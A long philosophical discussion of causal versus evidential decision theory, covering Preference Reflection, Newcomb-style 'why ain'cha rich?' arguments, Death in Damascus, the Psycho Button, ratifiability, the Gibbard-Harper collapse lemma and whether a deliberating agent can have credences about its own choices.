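Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, distinguishes the two attitudes grammatically. To prefer X evidentially is to judge that things are better if X is the case, while to prefer X causally is to judge that they would be better if X were the case. The daughter's hope is an evidential preference, and the doctor's judgement is a causal one. This explains how hope can violate the principle without fault, but it won't persuade an evidential theorist that choices should follow causal preferences, so it only partly answers Williams.

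### Preference Reflection and the suit of armour

Schwarz calls the modest principle behind the friend argument General Preference Reflection: an agent who prefers A to B conditional on every answer to a question should already prefer A to B. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, he explains that "prefers" means "regards as more choiceworthy". He accepts that the principle is false if preferring A means assigning it higher news value.

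He also states a special case, in which an agent who knows that A is objectively better than B should prefer A. He pictures a scale with the right act given her own information at one end and the right act given all the facts at the other. The better-informed friend is somewhere in between. He thinks that if the agent can already work out the verdict at some point further along the scale, her ignorance makes no practical difference.

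Ahmed has a counterexample that doesn't depend on news value. In Schwarz's version, a soldier can buy a suit of armour before tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. Armour would greatly improve his chances of survival, and he values his life far more than the drink, so he should buy the armour. Before he chooses, a time-traveller tells him whether he will survive. Ahmed thinks the soldier should then buy the drink whatever he hears, because the armour is a waste of money if he is going to die and he doesn't need it if he is going to live.

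With numbers, the case looks much like the lottery. Suppose survival is worth 100 to the soldier and the drink is worth 1. He has a 90% chance of surviving in armour and a 50% chance without it. The evidential formula assigns 90 to armour and 51 to the drink. If he hears that he will die, armour is worth 0 and the drink 1. If he hears that he will live, armour is worth 100 and the drink 101.

Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's intuition. Suppose the soldier hears that he will die and decides to buy the drink. He should now expect to die without armour. If armour never kills anyone who would have lived without it, the figures above imply a credence of 0.4 that he would survive only in armour and 0.1 that he would die regardless. Given that he dies without armour, there is therefore an 80% chance that armour would have saved him, so he can hardly be content with the drink. If he decides on the armour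 instead, he expects to die in it and would rather have had the drink. He can't be content with either decision.

If the soldier hears that he will live, he can be content with either choice, provided he doesn't care about injuries. Once he has decided on the drink, he expects to survive without armour and has no reason to buy any. If he has instead decided on the armour, he thinks there is a 44% chance that it will save his life and is glad to have it. Schwarz adds that the soldier could also remain undecided, at a point where he is confident but not certain that he won't buy the armour.

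Drink is therefore not clearly better after both announcements. On the figures above, the soldier prefers the drink after bad news only if he was already more than 99% sure that he would buy the armour, and after good news only if he was already about 99% sure that he wouldn't. He can't have been both, so Armour is not a counterexample to General Preference Reflection for a causal decision theorist. Schwarz expects people's intuitions about the case to divide along the same lines as their intuitions about Newcomb's problem. If they do, the case doesn't support either side.

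Schwarz has no proof that causal decision theory always satisfies General Preference Reflection. Arntzenius's argument provides one when causal situations are fine-grained enough to determine every outcome, since Weak Desire Reflection implies General Preference Reflection. The argument applies to an agent's evaluation at the moment she learns the answer, but not to what she might prefer after further deliberation, which can change her credences again.

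### The baseball bets

In Arntzenius's example of betting on the Yankees or the Red Sox, a reversal like the soldier's leads to a long-run loss. The Yankees win 90% of games. A bet on them pays $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't.

Harry went wrong by dividing the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". Arntzenius explains the mistake by imagining a large population in which half always bet on the Yankees and half on the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time for both groups, so which team wins is not correlated with how people bet. But 90% of the bets on the Yankees win, and only 10% of the bets on the Red Sox do. Arntzenius shows that if the situations are uncorrelated with the acts, and a bettor's credences match the actual frequencies, then maximising causal utility also maximises average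 winnings.

A causal theorist can reject Harry's division without the exception Arntzenius makes for Newcomb's problem. Harry's choice helps determine whether his bet wins, so "I win my bet" is not a causal situation.

Mary is an evidential theorist who hears from a perfect predictor whether she will win each bet. Before the announcement she prefers the Yankees bet, but she knows she will prefer the Red Sox bet whatever she hears. She therefore bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

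Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make two objections, the first of which is that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when it is coherent to believe that an act can affect the past. One difficulty with the set-up arises if a bettor resolves to back the Yankees on hearing "you will win" and the Red Sox on hearing "you will lose". If the Red Sox are going to win, neither announcement can be true, because he will back the Yankees and lose after hearing "you will win", and back the Red Sox and win after hearing "you will lose". So the predictor can't make reliable announcements to every bettor, and a bettor can't use this plan to profit from them.

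Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, but evidential decision theory doesn't recommend it yet. After the announcement, the theory recommends it and she expects it to do better. Among people told they will win, Red Sox backers gain $2 and Yankees backers gain $1. Among people told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Evidential decision theory seems to do badly only if one combines Mary's earlier expectation with the theory's later recommendation.

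Wells also shows that the causal theorist's profit of 70 cents a game isn't secure. Backing the Yankees has the higher causal utility only if her credence that they will win is above two-thirds. Once she hears that she will lose, she knows that the Yankees will win if and only if she backs the Red Sox. If she expects to follow her usual policy and back the Yankees, she should conclude that they will lose, and the Red Sox bet looks better. If she expects to back the Red Sox, the Yankees bet looks better. Arntzenius avoids this problem by assuming that she has no credences about her own bet, but the argument fails for a bettor who knows her own theory.

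### What remains of "why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers usually call the argument from riches "why ain'cha rich?". *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a version from Ahmed and Price, whose conclusion is that causal decision theory recommends the foreseeably worse option.

Causal theorists usually reply that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. Wells illustrates this with an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both, the one-boxers end up far richer, even though each of them gave up $1,000 and gained nothing by it. Arntzenius has a similar case in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor still rewards people who will take only one. People who take one box even though they can see money in both end up richer than both evidential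 and causal theorists, but their choice is not rational under either theory.

In both the transparent-box case and the baseball case, Ahmed thinks that what matters is the return an agent can foresee given what she knows when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee $1,000,000, and Mary, once she hears that she will win, can foresee a better return from the Red Sox. Schwarz responds in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)* that this standard amounts to evaluating acts by their conditional expected return, which is evidential decision theory. Comparing winnings is relevant only between people who face the same choice. Ahmed counts two choices as the same if the agents have the same information, while Schwarz also requires the relevant facts outside their control to be the same. One-boxers do better by Ahmed's standard and two-boxers by Schwarz's, and Schwarz admits that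 he can't justify his own without begging the question.

Wells tries to break the deadlock with a case in which everyone has an equal opportunity. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. The case also includes a predictor and a signal light, arranged so that an evidential theorist will pay for the box if she sees the light. She therefore pays a smaller sum not to see it. On average, she loses $1,000, while a causal theorist gains $1,000.

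According to Weatherson, Ahmed replies that the two agents begin with different evidence, since each knows how she will choose later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If that difference makes the comparison unfair, the original argument against causal decision theory is unfair too. This seems right, and it is awkward for Ahmed, though it doesn't show that Wells's own comparison is fair.

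Weatherson's own example avoids the dispute. A player sees how a fair coin lands and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted her strategy but hasn't seen the coin, hears her and guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are as follows:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

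After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an evidential theorist says "Down", because she expects the demon to have predicted this and to guess correctly, which gives her 44. If her strategy were to say "Up" after tails too, the demon would learn nothing and guess at random, and her average after tails would be 34. The evidential theorist therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "Up" both times, so the demon learns nothing and she averages 127. Weatherson points out that another causal theory, Arntzenius's, agrees with evidential decision theory here, so its followers would average 42 too.

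The large average depends on the payoff of 400, which the player can get only after heads. Evidential theorists and Gallow's followers disagree only about what to do after tails. If the 400 were less than 60, the evidential theorist would have the higher average, although neither would act differently. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently rely on the argument from riches. He doesn't claim that it supports Gallow's theory, whose followers still earn less in Newcomb's problem.

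In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case in which they think the evidential theorist gains nothing. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John doesn't know which round he is in, but he is sure that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

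If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the chance is lower, because some red lights are fakes that he has paid for. In a version of the case in which the lights also differ in brightness, it falls to about 87%. If John hates torture enough, he should pay according to evidential decision theory, even though paying can't change how the coin landed.

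People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they have less money. An evidential theorist could count red lights instead of people and point out that torture follows a smaller share of the payers' red lights. But John wants to avoid torture, and extra harmless red lights don't help him do that.

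## Decision instability and ratifiable acts

An agent's own decision gives her evidence, just as outside events like John's red lights and the baseball predictor's announcements do. Decision instability arises in some problems because this evidence gives her a reason to prefer a different act, whichever available act she decides on.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper cite a version from a 1934 Somerset Maugham play, but they think the story is much older.

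This becomes a decision problem if Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago using highly accurate predictions of where people will be. The man knows that he will die if and only if he is in the city that the book lists for him tomorrow. Suppose the predictions are 90% reliable for either city, and count survival as 10 and death as 0.

| | The book lists Damascus | The book lists Aleppo |
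|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Nothing the man does now can change the book. If he thinks the book is equally likely to list either city, each choice has a causal utility of 5. But suppose he decides on Aleppo. His credence that the book lists Aleppo rises to 0.9, so going there is worth 1 and staying in Damascus is worth 9. If he then decides to stay instead, the figures swap. Whenever he is more than 50% confident that he will be in one city, the other looks better.

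An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this problem. Both acts are equally bad news, each with a value of 1, and learning which one she will perform doesn't make her prefer the other.

### The Psycho Button

Death in Damascus is symmetrical, so few people have a firm view about which city the man should choose. Andy Egan's 2007 paper *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* describes a less symmetrical case. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Egan thinks Paul should not press the button, but that pressing it is the right choice under causal decision theory.

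Arntzenius calls the agent Johnny and gives him these utilities:

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −100 | 10 |
| Don't push | 0 | 0 |

Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. Given that he pushes, it is 0.9, and given that he doesn't, it is 0. Pushing the button won't turn him into a psychopath, so the two columns are his causal situations. Before he decides, pushing has a causal utility of

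0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

and not pushing has a causal utility of 0. Suppose he therefore decides to push. He hasn't pushed yet, but he is sure that he will, so his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9. Pushing now has a causal utility of

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

If Johnny decides to push, pushing is then worth −89 (Arntzenius's paper has −80, which is a misprint). Not pushing is still worth 0, so he regrets his decision as soon as he has made it. If he decides not to push, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath. Pushing is then worth 10, so he regrets that decision too. The regret is much worse if he decides to push, because he then thinks he is giving up 89 units rather than 10.

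According to Egan, nearly everyone shares his judgement about the button, but he admits that some people disagree with him about Murder Lesion, a similar case in which a would-be assassin may have a lesion that spoils her aim. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, suspects that moral qualms about killing influence these judgements, even when the example stipulates that the agent has none. Arntzenius says he has no strong intuition about the button. He can imagine a causal decision theorist replying that pushing is only evidence that Johnny is a psychopath, just as two-boxing is only evidence that box A is empty.

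Others have turned this reply into an argument. Ahmed claims in *Smokers and psychos* that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends the theory by appealing to what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if we combine one view of which options decision theory evaluates with an account of intentions like Michael Bratman's.

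Intuition alone is therefore a weak basis for rejecting the theory. Arntzenius's complaint is different, and the comparison with Newcomb's problem does not resolve it. When Mary decides to take both boxes, she receives bad news but still thinks she has chosen the better act. Johnny breaks Piaf's maxim because, whatever he decides, he does not think he has chosen the better act.

### Why Weak Desire Reflection allows the regret

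Johnny nevertheless satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. His credence that he is a psychopath must equal 0.9 times his credence that he will push, because he is certain that he isn't one if he doesn't push. His credence that he will push is therefore 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%. If he learns that he will push, pushing will be worth −89. If he learns that he won't, it will be worth 10. His expectation of its later value is

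(0.01 / 0.9) × (−89) + (1 − 0.01 / 0.9) × 10 = 8.9

which is exactly its present value. Not pushing is worth 0 throughout.

The equation would also hold if Johnny had started out less sure whether he would push. With a credence of 0.5 that he will push, his credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.45, and pushing would have a causal utility of −39.5, halfway between −89 and 10. Both cases satisfy the principle, though causal utility favours pushing in one and not pushing in the other.

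Under Weak Desire Reflection, the present value of an act A is a weighted average of its later values over everything the agent might learn, including that she will do something else. Regret about A depends only on how A compares with the alternatives once she has decided on A. If she thinks she is unlikely to decide on A, that case has little weight in the average, so A can look disastrous after she decides on it without its present value being much lower. Weak Desire Reflection therefore can't exclude foreseeable regret by itself.

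The argument from the better-informed friend doesn't help Johnny either. A friend who has learned only that Johnny will push would advise him not to, and one who has learned only that he won't would advise him to push. Unlike Mary in Newcomb's problem, Johnny can't predict the advice unless he knows what he will do. If he then follows the advice, the friend was wrong about what he would do.

### Ratifiable acts

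Ruling out this sort of regret requires a condition on what the agent would think after choosing a particular act. Jeffrey proposed one in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), as a way of defending evidential decision theory. He wanted an evidential theorist to be able to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His idea was that she should choose an act that still has the highest news value once she takes into account that she has decided on it. With V for news value, an act A is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense if, for every alternative B,

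V(A, given a decision to do A) ≥ V(B, given a decision to do A)

In Arntzenius's version of Newcomb's problem, Mary types her choice into a computer. Suppose the predictor forecasts her decision, with 90% reliability, and that typing errors tell her nothing more about what he forecast. The news values are then as follows:

| | Types "box A only" | Types "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision to take box A only | 9 | 10 |
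| Given a decision to take both boxes | 1 | 2 |

If Mary has decided to take only box A, she is 90% confident that it holds $10, but she would do better if her finger slipped and she got both boxes. Taking only box A is therefore not ratifiable. Taking both boxes is ratifiable because, once she has decided to do so, it is worth an expected $2, while taking only box A is worth $1.

Jeffrey's definition depends on the possibility that the agent decides on one act and performs another. If Mary were certain that she would carry out her decision, then given a decision to take only box A, her credence that she takes both boxes would be 0. The news value of taking both would then be undefined, so she could not compare it with that of taking only box A.

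The standard objection is that this gap between choosing and performing does not always support two-boxing. Suppose the predictor can foresee what Mary will type, mistakes included. Whatever she has decided, typing "both boxes" is then strong evidence that box A is empty, so it has a news value of 2, and typing "box A only" has a news value of 9. Only one-boxing is now ratifiable. Jeffrey's defence therefore leads to two-boxing only if the predictor foresees what Mary decides and not what she types. A causal theorist thinks this difference should not matter, because in both versions the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

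Another defence of evidential decision theory, the tickle defence, has a similar weakness. Ellery Eells argued that if an agent knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections, including that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires well enough. It also cites Huttegger's point that evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

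The gap between deciding and acting can also make an evidential theorist regret her decisions. Without it, she doesn't push in Johnny's problem, because pushing has a news value of −89 and not pushing has a news value of 0. Arntzenius points out that she won't regret this if she learns from her decision only what she will do, she conditionalises, and her credences conditional on pushing stay defined and unchanged. But Jeffrey's defence requires decisions to change these conditional credences. Suppose a decision not to push makes her certain that she isn't a psychopath, even if she then pushes by accident. Given that decision, pushing has a news value of 10, so not pushing isn't ratifiable for her either.

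The causal version of ratifiability doesn't need the gap. Let CU_A(B) be the causal utility of B, calculated on the supposition that the agent has chosen A:

CU_A(B) = the sum, over causal situations K, of Cr(K | A is chosen) × EU_K(B)

An act A is causally ratifiable if CU_A(A) is at least as great as CU_A(B) for every alternative B, where CU_A(B) is the causal expected utility of B on the supposition that the agent performs A. This supposition changes only her credences in the causal situations. If each situation specifies what every act would bring about, she can evaluate B within it even if she is certain she won't perform B.

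In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same figures as the table above, but it no longer matters whether the predictor can foresee slips of the finger. Two-boxing is a dollar better on either supposition, so it is the only ratifiable act. Death in Damascus and the Psycho Button have no ratifiable act.

Schwarz thinks causal decision theorists should accept ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice. Otherwise, he argues, their theory would permit an agent to choose an act while knowing that another is guaranteed to be better.

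### The collapse lemma

It may seem odd that causal utilities change when an agent learns what she will do. Johnny's causal beliefs haven't changed, since he thought all along that the button kills psychopaths and doesn't create them.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, explains that this instability arises because causal decision theory evaluates acts using the agent's current credences about facts outside her control. When her act is evidence about such a fact, becoming more confident that she will perform the act changes her credence in the fact, which changes the evaluation. Johnny's credence that he would die if he pushed is 0.01 at first, the same as his credence that he is a psychopath. Both rise to 0.9 when he decides to push.

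A short proof makes the connection exact. Gibbard and Harper state causal decision theory in terms of counterfactuals. Write A > S for the claim that if the agent performed A, then S would be the case. Causal utility uses her credence in A > S where evidential decision theory uses her credence in S given A. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, draws attention to a result in Gibbard and Harper's paper about what happens to this credence when the agent learns that she will perform A:

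1. By the definition of conditional credence, Cr(A > S | A) is her credence that A > S and A are both true, divided by her credence in A.
2. If A is true, then A > S is true exactly when S is true. "A > S and A" is therefore equivalent to "S and A".
3. So Cr(A > S | A) equals Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), which is Cr(S | A).

Once an agent is certain that she will perform an act, its causal utility therefore equals the evidential utility it had before. Johnny's figure of −89 is also the evidential utility of pushing. An evidential theorist values Mary's one-boxing at 9 and her two-boxing at 2 from the start, and Mary's causal utility for each act becomes the same value when she decides on it.

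Gibbard and Harper base the second step on conditional excluded middle, the principle that either S would be true if the agent performed A, or S would be false if the agent performed A. Lewis rejected this principle because of chancy events. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it is strange to insist that exactly one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" is true. He replaced these counterfactuals with ones about chances, such as "if I tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 0.5". Fusco shows that the collapse happens for this version too.

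By the lemma, evaluating each act using the causal beliefs the agent would have if she chose it is just evidential decision theory. This rule is a tempting response to the Psycho Button because it gives −89 for pushing and 0 for not pushing, as Egan would want. But it also implies that Mary should take one box in Newcomb's problem, where Egan believes two-boxing is right, so he can't rely on it for both cases. According to Fusco, Egan presents his examples as an argument against classical causal decision theory and doesn't endorse the rule.

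Ratifiability is different because it evaluates the alternatives on the same supposition as the chosen act. Gibbard and Harper noticed that the collapse affects only the act the agent has decided on. Given that Mary has chosen one box, one-boxing has a causal utility of 9 and two-boxing has a causal utility of 10, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. The tempting rule recommends one-boxing because it uses two-boxing's evidential utility of 2 instead.

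In *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (2022), Fusco questions whether the evidence an agent creates by choosing should have the same authority as ordinary evidence. An agent can choose whether her later evidence will support a claim about the past without being able to choose whether the claim is true. Fusco raises this doubt to defend causal decision theory against Egan, but it also applies to ratifiability, which relies on the beliefs an agent would have after choosing. If those beliefs deserve less trust, so does any regret that depends on them.

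### Problems with no ratifiable act

In Death in Damascus, adding an option can give the man a ratifiable choice. Suppose he has a fair coin, and Death can predict a decision to toss it but not how it will land. If the man decides to let the coin choose his city, the book is equally likely to list either one. Given that decision, tossing the coin and going straight to either city are each worth 5, so the decision is ratifiable. Harper, who long defended ratifiability as a requirement on rational choice, says this seems as good as the man can do in a terrible situation.

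Gibbard later objected that such a strategy is only weakly ratifiable. After deciding to toss the coin, the man thinks he would do just as well by going straight to Aleppo, even though that choice isn't ratifiable. So he has no expected-utility reason to go through with the toss. The problem also remains if he has no coin.

Schwarz replies in *CDT for reflective agents* that, under causal decision theory, an agent like Johnny should stay undecided, with credences about his own act that make the two options equally attractive. If pushing is rational and Johnny knows that he is rational, he should expect to push, and so should already suspect that he is a psychopath. In the figures above, pushing has a causal utility of 8.9 only because Johnny is almost 99% confident that he won't do it. Deciding not to push is no better, because it makes pushing look safe.

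Ahmed argues that causal decision theory is committed to pushing anyway. Call Johnny's button A, and imagine a button B that also kills all psychopaths but costs 1 unit to press. Pressing B is no evidence that one is a psychopath. The argument compares three choices:

- Between B and doing nothing, Johnny should press B, which is worth 7.9.
- Between A and B, causal decision theory says that he should press A, because it is better by 1 unit whether or not he is a psychopath.
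- So between A and doing nothing, Ahmed concludes, he should press A.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else Johnny could do. If his only options are A and B, he should expect to press A and be 90% confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing A is then worth −89 and pressing B −90. If he can also do nothing, he shouldn't expect to press A, and his credence that he is a psychopath should be much lower. The argument Schwarz is answering works only if Johnny's credences stay the same across all three choices. This seems a good reply, since anyone's confidence that she will choose an act should depend on whether she has a better alternative. But it makes causal preferences depend on which options are available in a way that evidential preferences do not.

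Staying undecided doesn't always resolve the instability. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz discusses cases in which a predictor can also foresee how an agent's indecision will end, so that no state of indecision is stable either. Perhaps every act is then forbidden and the agent is in a rational dilemma, or decision theory gives no guidance, or it is indeterminate what she may do, or a backup rule permits some unratifiable acts. Schwarz isn't sure which of these is right.

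### Several ratifiable acts

In other problems, ratifiability excludes too little. Suppose an infallible predictor has put $10 in the left box if he expected Mary to choose it, or $1 in the right box if he expected her to choose that one, and has left the other box empty. Whichever box she chooses, she will be certain that it holds the money and that the other is empty. Both choices are therefore ratifiable, as they were for the soldier who had heard that he would survive the battle.

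Most people would say that Mary should take the left box. But if her credence that she will take it is q, the left box has a causal utility of 10q and the right box has a causal utility of 1 − q, so the right box looks better whenever q is below 1/11. A causal theorist who starts out convinced that she will take the right box therefore sees no reason to change her mind and leaves with $1.

Schwarz asks whether every stable outcome like this is acceptable, or only those the agent could reach by suitable deliberation, or only the best ones. He prefers the last answer, but it requires a measure of how good each outcome is. An obvious measure is how good each act looks supposing Mary has chosen it, which is 10 for the left box and 1 for the right. By the collapse lemma, these are the acts' evidential utilities.

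Choosing between ratifiable acts by their news value doesn't turn causal decision theory into evidential decision theory, since one-boxing in Newcomb's problem isn't ratifiable and so isn't a candidate. But a causal theorist who chooses this way has to explain why news value should matter here and nowhere else.

### A terrible ratifiable act

Egan once thought that ratifiability might give the right answer in his cases, but an example from Anil Gupta changed his mind. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how lesions are distributed in the population, cigar smokers would tend to be better off with cigarettes and cigarette smokers with cigars, but both would tend to be worst off not smoking. Non-smokers tend to be best off as they are, so not smoking is the only ratifiable option. Yet if Samantha finds herself deciding on cigars, she has excellent reason to think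 that not smoking would be the worst thing she could do. Egan thinks it would clearly be irrational for her to give up smoking just because that choice is ratifiable.

Harper responds that Samantha could choose at random between cigars and cigarettes, with probabilities that make them equally attractive. That choice would be ratifiable, and clearly better than not smoking. Schwarz rules out this solution with a case he calls Dionysos in Damascus, where the predictor can foresee what the agent will do even if she leaves it undecided.

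A traveller can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. If the god Dionysos has predicted that she will choose Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet her there and involve her in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he has predicted Homs, he will release a toxic gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god, Alastor, will torture her savagely if she goes to Homs, whatever Dionysos has predicted.

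| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Suppose the predictions are certain to be right. If the traveller decides on Aleppo, going there is worth −1 and staying in Damascus is worth 0, so Aleppo isn't ratifiable. The same reasoning rules out Damascus. If she stays undecided between the two, she can be sure Dionysos will find her, but she thinks deliberately choosing either city would have given her an even chance of avoiding him. Choosing would be worth −0.5 instead of −1, so the indecision isn't stable. If she decides on Homs, she expects the gas. Going to Homs is then worth −20 and going to either of the other cities is worth −25, so Homs is the only ratifiable act.

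Schwarz says it would be intuitively crazy to go to Homs. The traveller would be choosing torture because she expects a gas attack that she has no reason to expect unless she chooses torture. If she divides the rest of her credence equally between the other two cities, Homs has the highest causal utility only when she is more than about 66% confident that she will go there.

But Schwarz also sees that she could defend the choice as two-boxers defend theirs. She could say that Dionysos predicted she would be rational and prepared the gas accordingly, and that she can do nothing about it now. She might wish he had thought her irrational, because then she would have had better options. Anyone who accepts this defence of two-boxing needs a reason to reject it here.

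Schwarz also considers a rule that would let the traveller avoid Homs. She could first give each group of acts the average expected utility of its members. If she supposes that she will go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, with equal credence in each, both acts are worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10. The group is therefore ratifiable, and better than Homs, which is worth −20 if she supposes that she will go there. She could then ignore Homs and choose between the other two cities. Since neither act nor any state of indecision is stable in that smaller problem, the rule permits either city. Like the measure for choosing between Mary's boxes, the rule ranks the candidates by how good each looks when the agent supposes she has chosen it.

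In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow agrees that the traveller should choose Aleppo or Damascus, but for a different reason. He thinks she should choose the act that gives her the best news about how much good her choice is doing. If she goes to Homs, she will think she is 5 units better off than she would have been in either of the other cities. If she goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, she will think she is 9 units better off than she would have been in Homs. Gallow then changes the two payoffs of −25 to −30. Now if she goes to Homs, she will think she is 10 units better off, while the figure for the other cities is still 9, so he says she should go to Homs.

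Gallow's reply matches the intuition about Schwarz's original case, but it probably won't satisfy people who have it. With the new payoffs, the traveller still expects −20 if she goes to Homs and −1 if she goes to Aleppo, and choosing torture seems just as crazy as before. Gallow accepts that going to Homs gives her terrible news about the world, but he doesn't count such news as a reason to stay away.

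## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Johnny's verdict on the Psycho Button depends on how likely he thinks he is to push it. Some philosophers deny that he can have any credence about this while he is making up his mind. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi's restriction covers only the choice an agent is making now, so she can still predict other people's choices and her own later ones.

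### Whether act credences have a role

*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) reconstructs the arguments on both sides. Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's act credences, her probabilities for which act she will choose, don't affect her choice. She compares how much she likes what each act would lead to and picks the act she likes most, however probable it was that she would pick it. Nobody could work out her act credences from her choices or preferences, so Spohn sees no reason to include them in the theory.

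Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) and Alan Hájek (2016) reply that an act credence may be legitimate even if it plays no role in a decision, so Spohn would have to show that having one does some harm. Hájek adds that some theories use act credences, including versions of causal decision theory in which acts are correlated with causal situations.

For example, if Johnny's credence that he will push is q, then his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9q, and pushing has a causal utility of 10 − 99q. He prefers pushing if q is below about 10% and prefers not pushing if it is above. Johnny's other credences determine q, so Spohn can't remove q without also removing one of them.

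Joyce (2002) thinks an agent needs credences about her own acts to see those acts as under her control. On his account, she controls an act if she is certain that deciding on it would make her do it. This certainty requires credences about her decisions, and he argues that she can't have those without also having credences about her acts.

### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's other argument starts from the idea that credences show up in the odds at which people will bet. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains. Bets on one's own acts don't follow this pattern. Suppose Mary values an evening at home at $5 and a concert at $8, and someone offers her a bet that she will stay at home:

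- If she pays $1 and gets back $3 for staying in, her gain is $2. Staying in is then worth $7, so she turns the bet down and goes to the concert.
- If she pays $96 and gets back $100 for staying in, her gain is $4. Staying in is then worth $9, so she takes the bet and stays at home.

If Mary's bets revealed her credence that she will stay in, turning down the first bet would mean it was at most one-third, and accepting the second would mean it was at least 0.96. No credence fits both. Mary ignores the odds and takes any bet that gains her more than $3, because that is enough to change what she does.

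Levi uses bets to argue that a deliberating agent's credence in her own act would have to be 0 or 1. In Joyce's reconstruction, the agent names a number p and receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if she does A, or 1 − p² dollars if she doesn't. If A were an event outside her control, such as rain, she would expect to earn the most by naming her real credence. But she controls A, so she can get the full dollar by naming 1 and doing A, or by naming 0 and not doing A. If she prefers A and knows she is rational, she will name 1 and do A. Levi infers that her credence is 1 in A and 0 in the alternative.

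Rabinowicz and Hájek reject the premise that credences are betting rates, on which both arguments rely. Offering someone a bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it, so the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Before anyone offers Mary a gain of $4 for staying in, she can be confident that she will go to the concert. Rabinowicz also objects that Spohn's argument would rule out credences about future acts as well, since a bet on what Mary will do next week would change her incentives in the same way.

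Joyce objects to a different step in Levi's argument. The bet shows that the agent is certain of her act once she has decided, but it doesn't show what her credence was while she was deliberating. These replies seem right, and even Herrmann, who is more sympathetic to Levi than the other critics are, finds them persuasive.

### Levi's argument from vacuity

Levi has a better argument, which doesn't need bets. He thinks an agent should be able to use the principles of rational choice to criticise her own options. They must therefore be able to rule out something that she could do. Joyce breaks the argument into two premises:

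1. An agent who has credences about her present acts must give credence 0 to any act that it would be irrational for her to choose.
2. Once she gives an act credence 0, she no longer regards it as available.

An agent who knows the values of her options and is certain that she will choose rationally therefore regards only rational acts as available, so the principles of rational choice rule out none of the acts she is considering. Suppose studying is worth 7 to a student and not studying is worth 4. If she knows these values and is certain that she will choose rationally, she is certain that she will study. She then no longer sees not studying as an option, so the advice to study rules out nothing for her.

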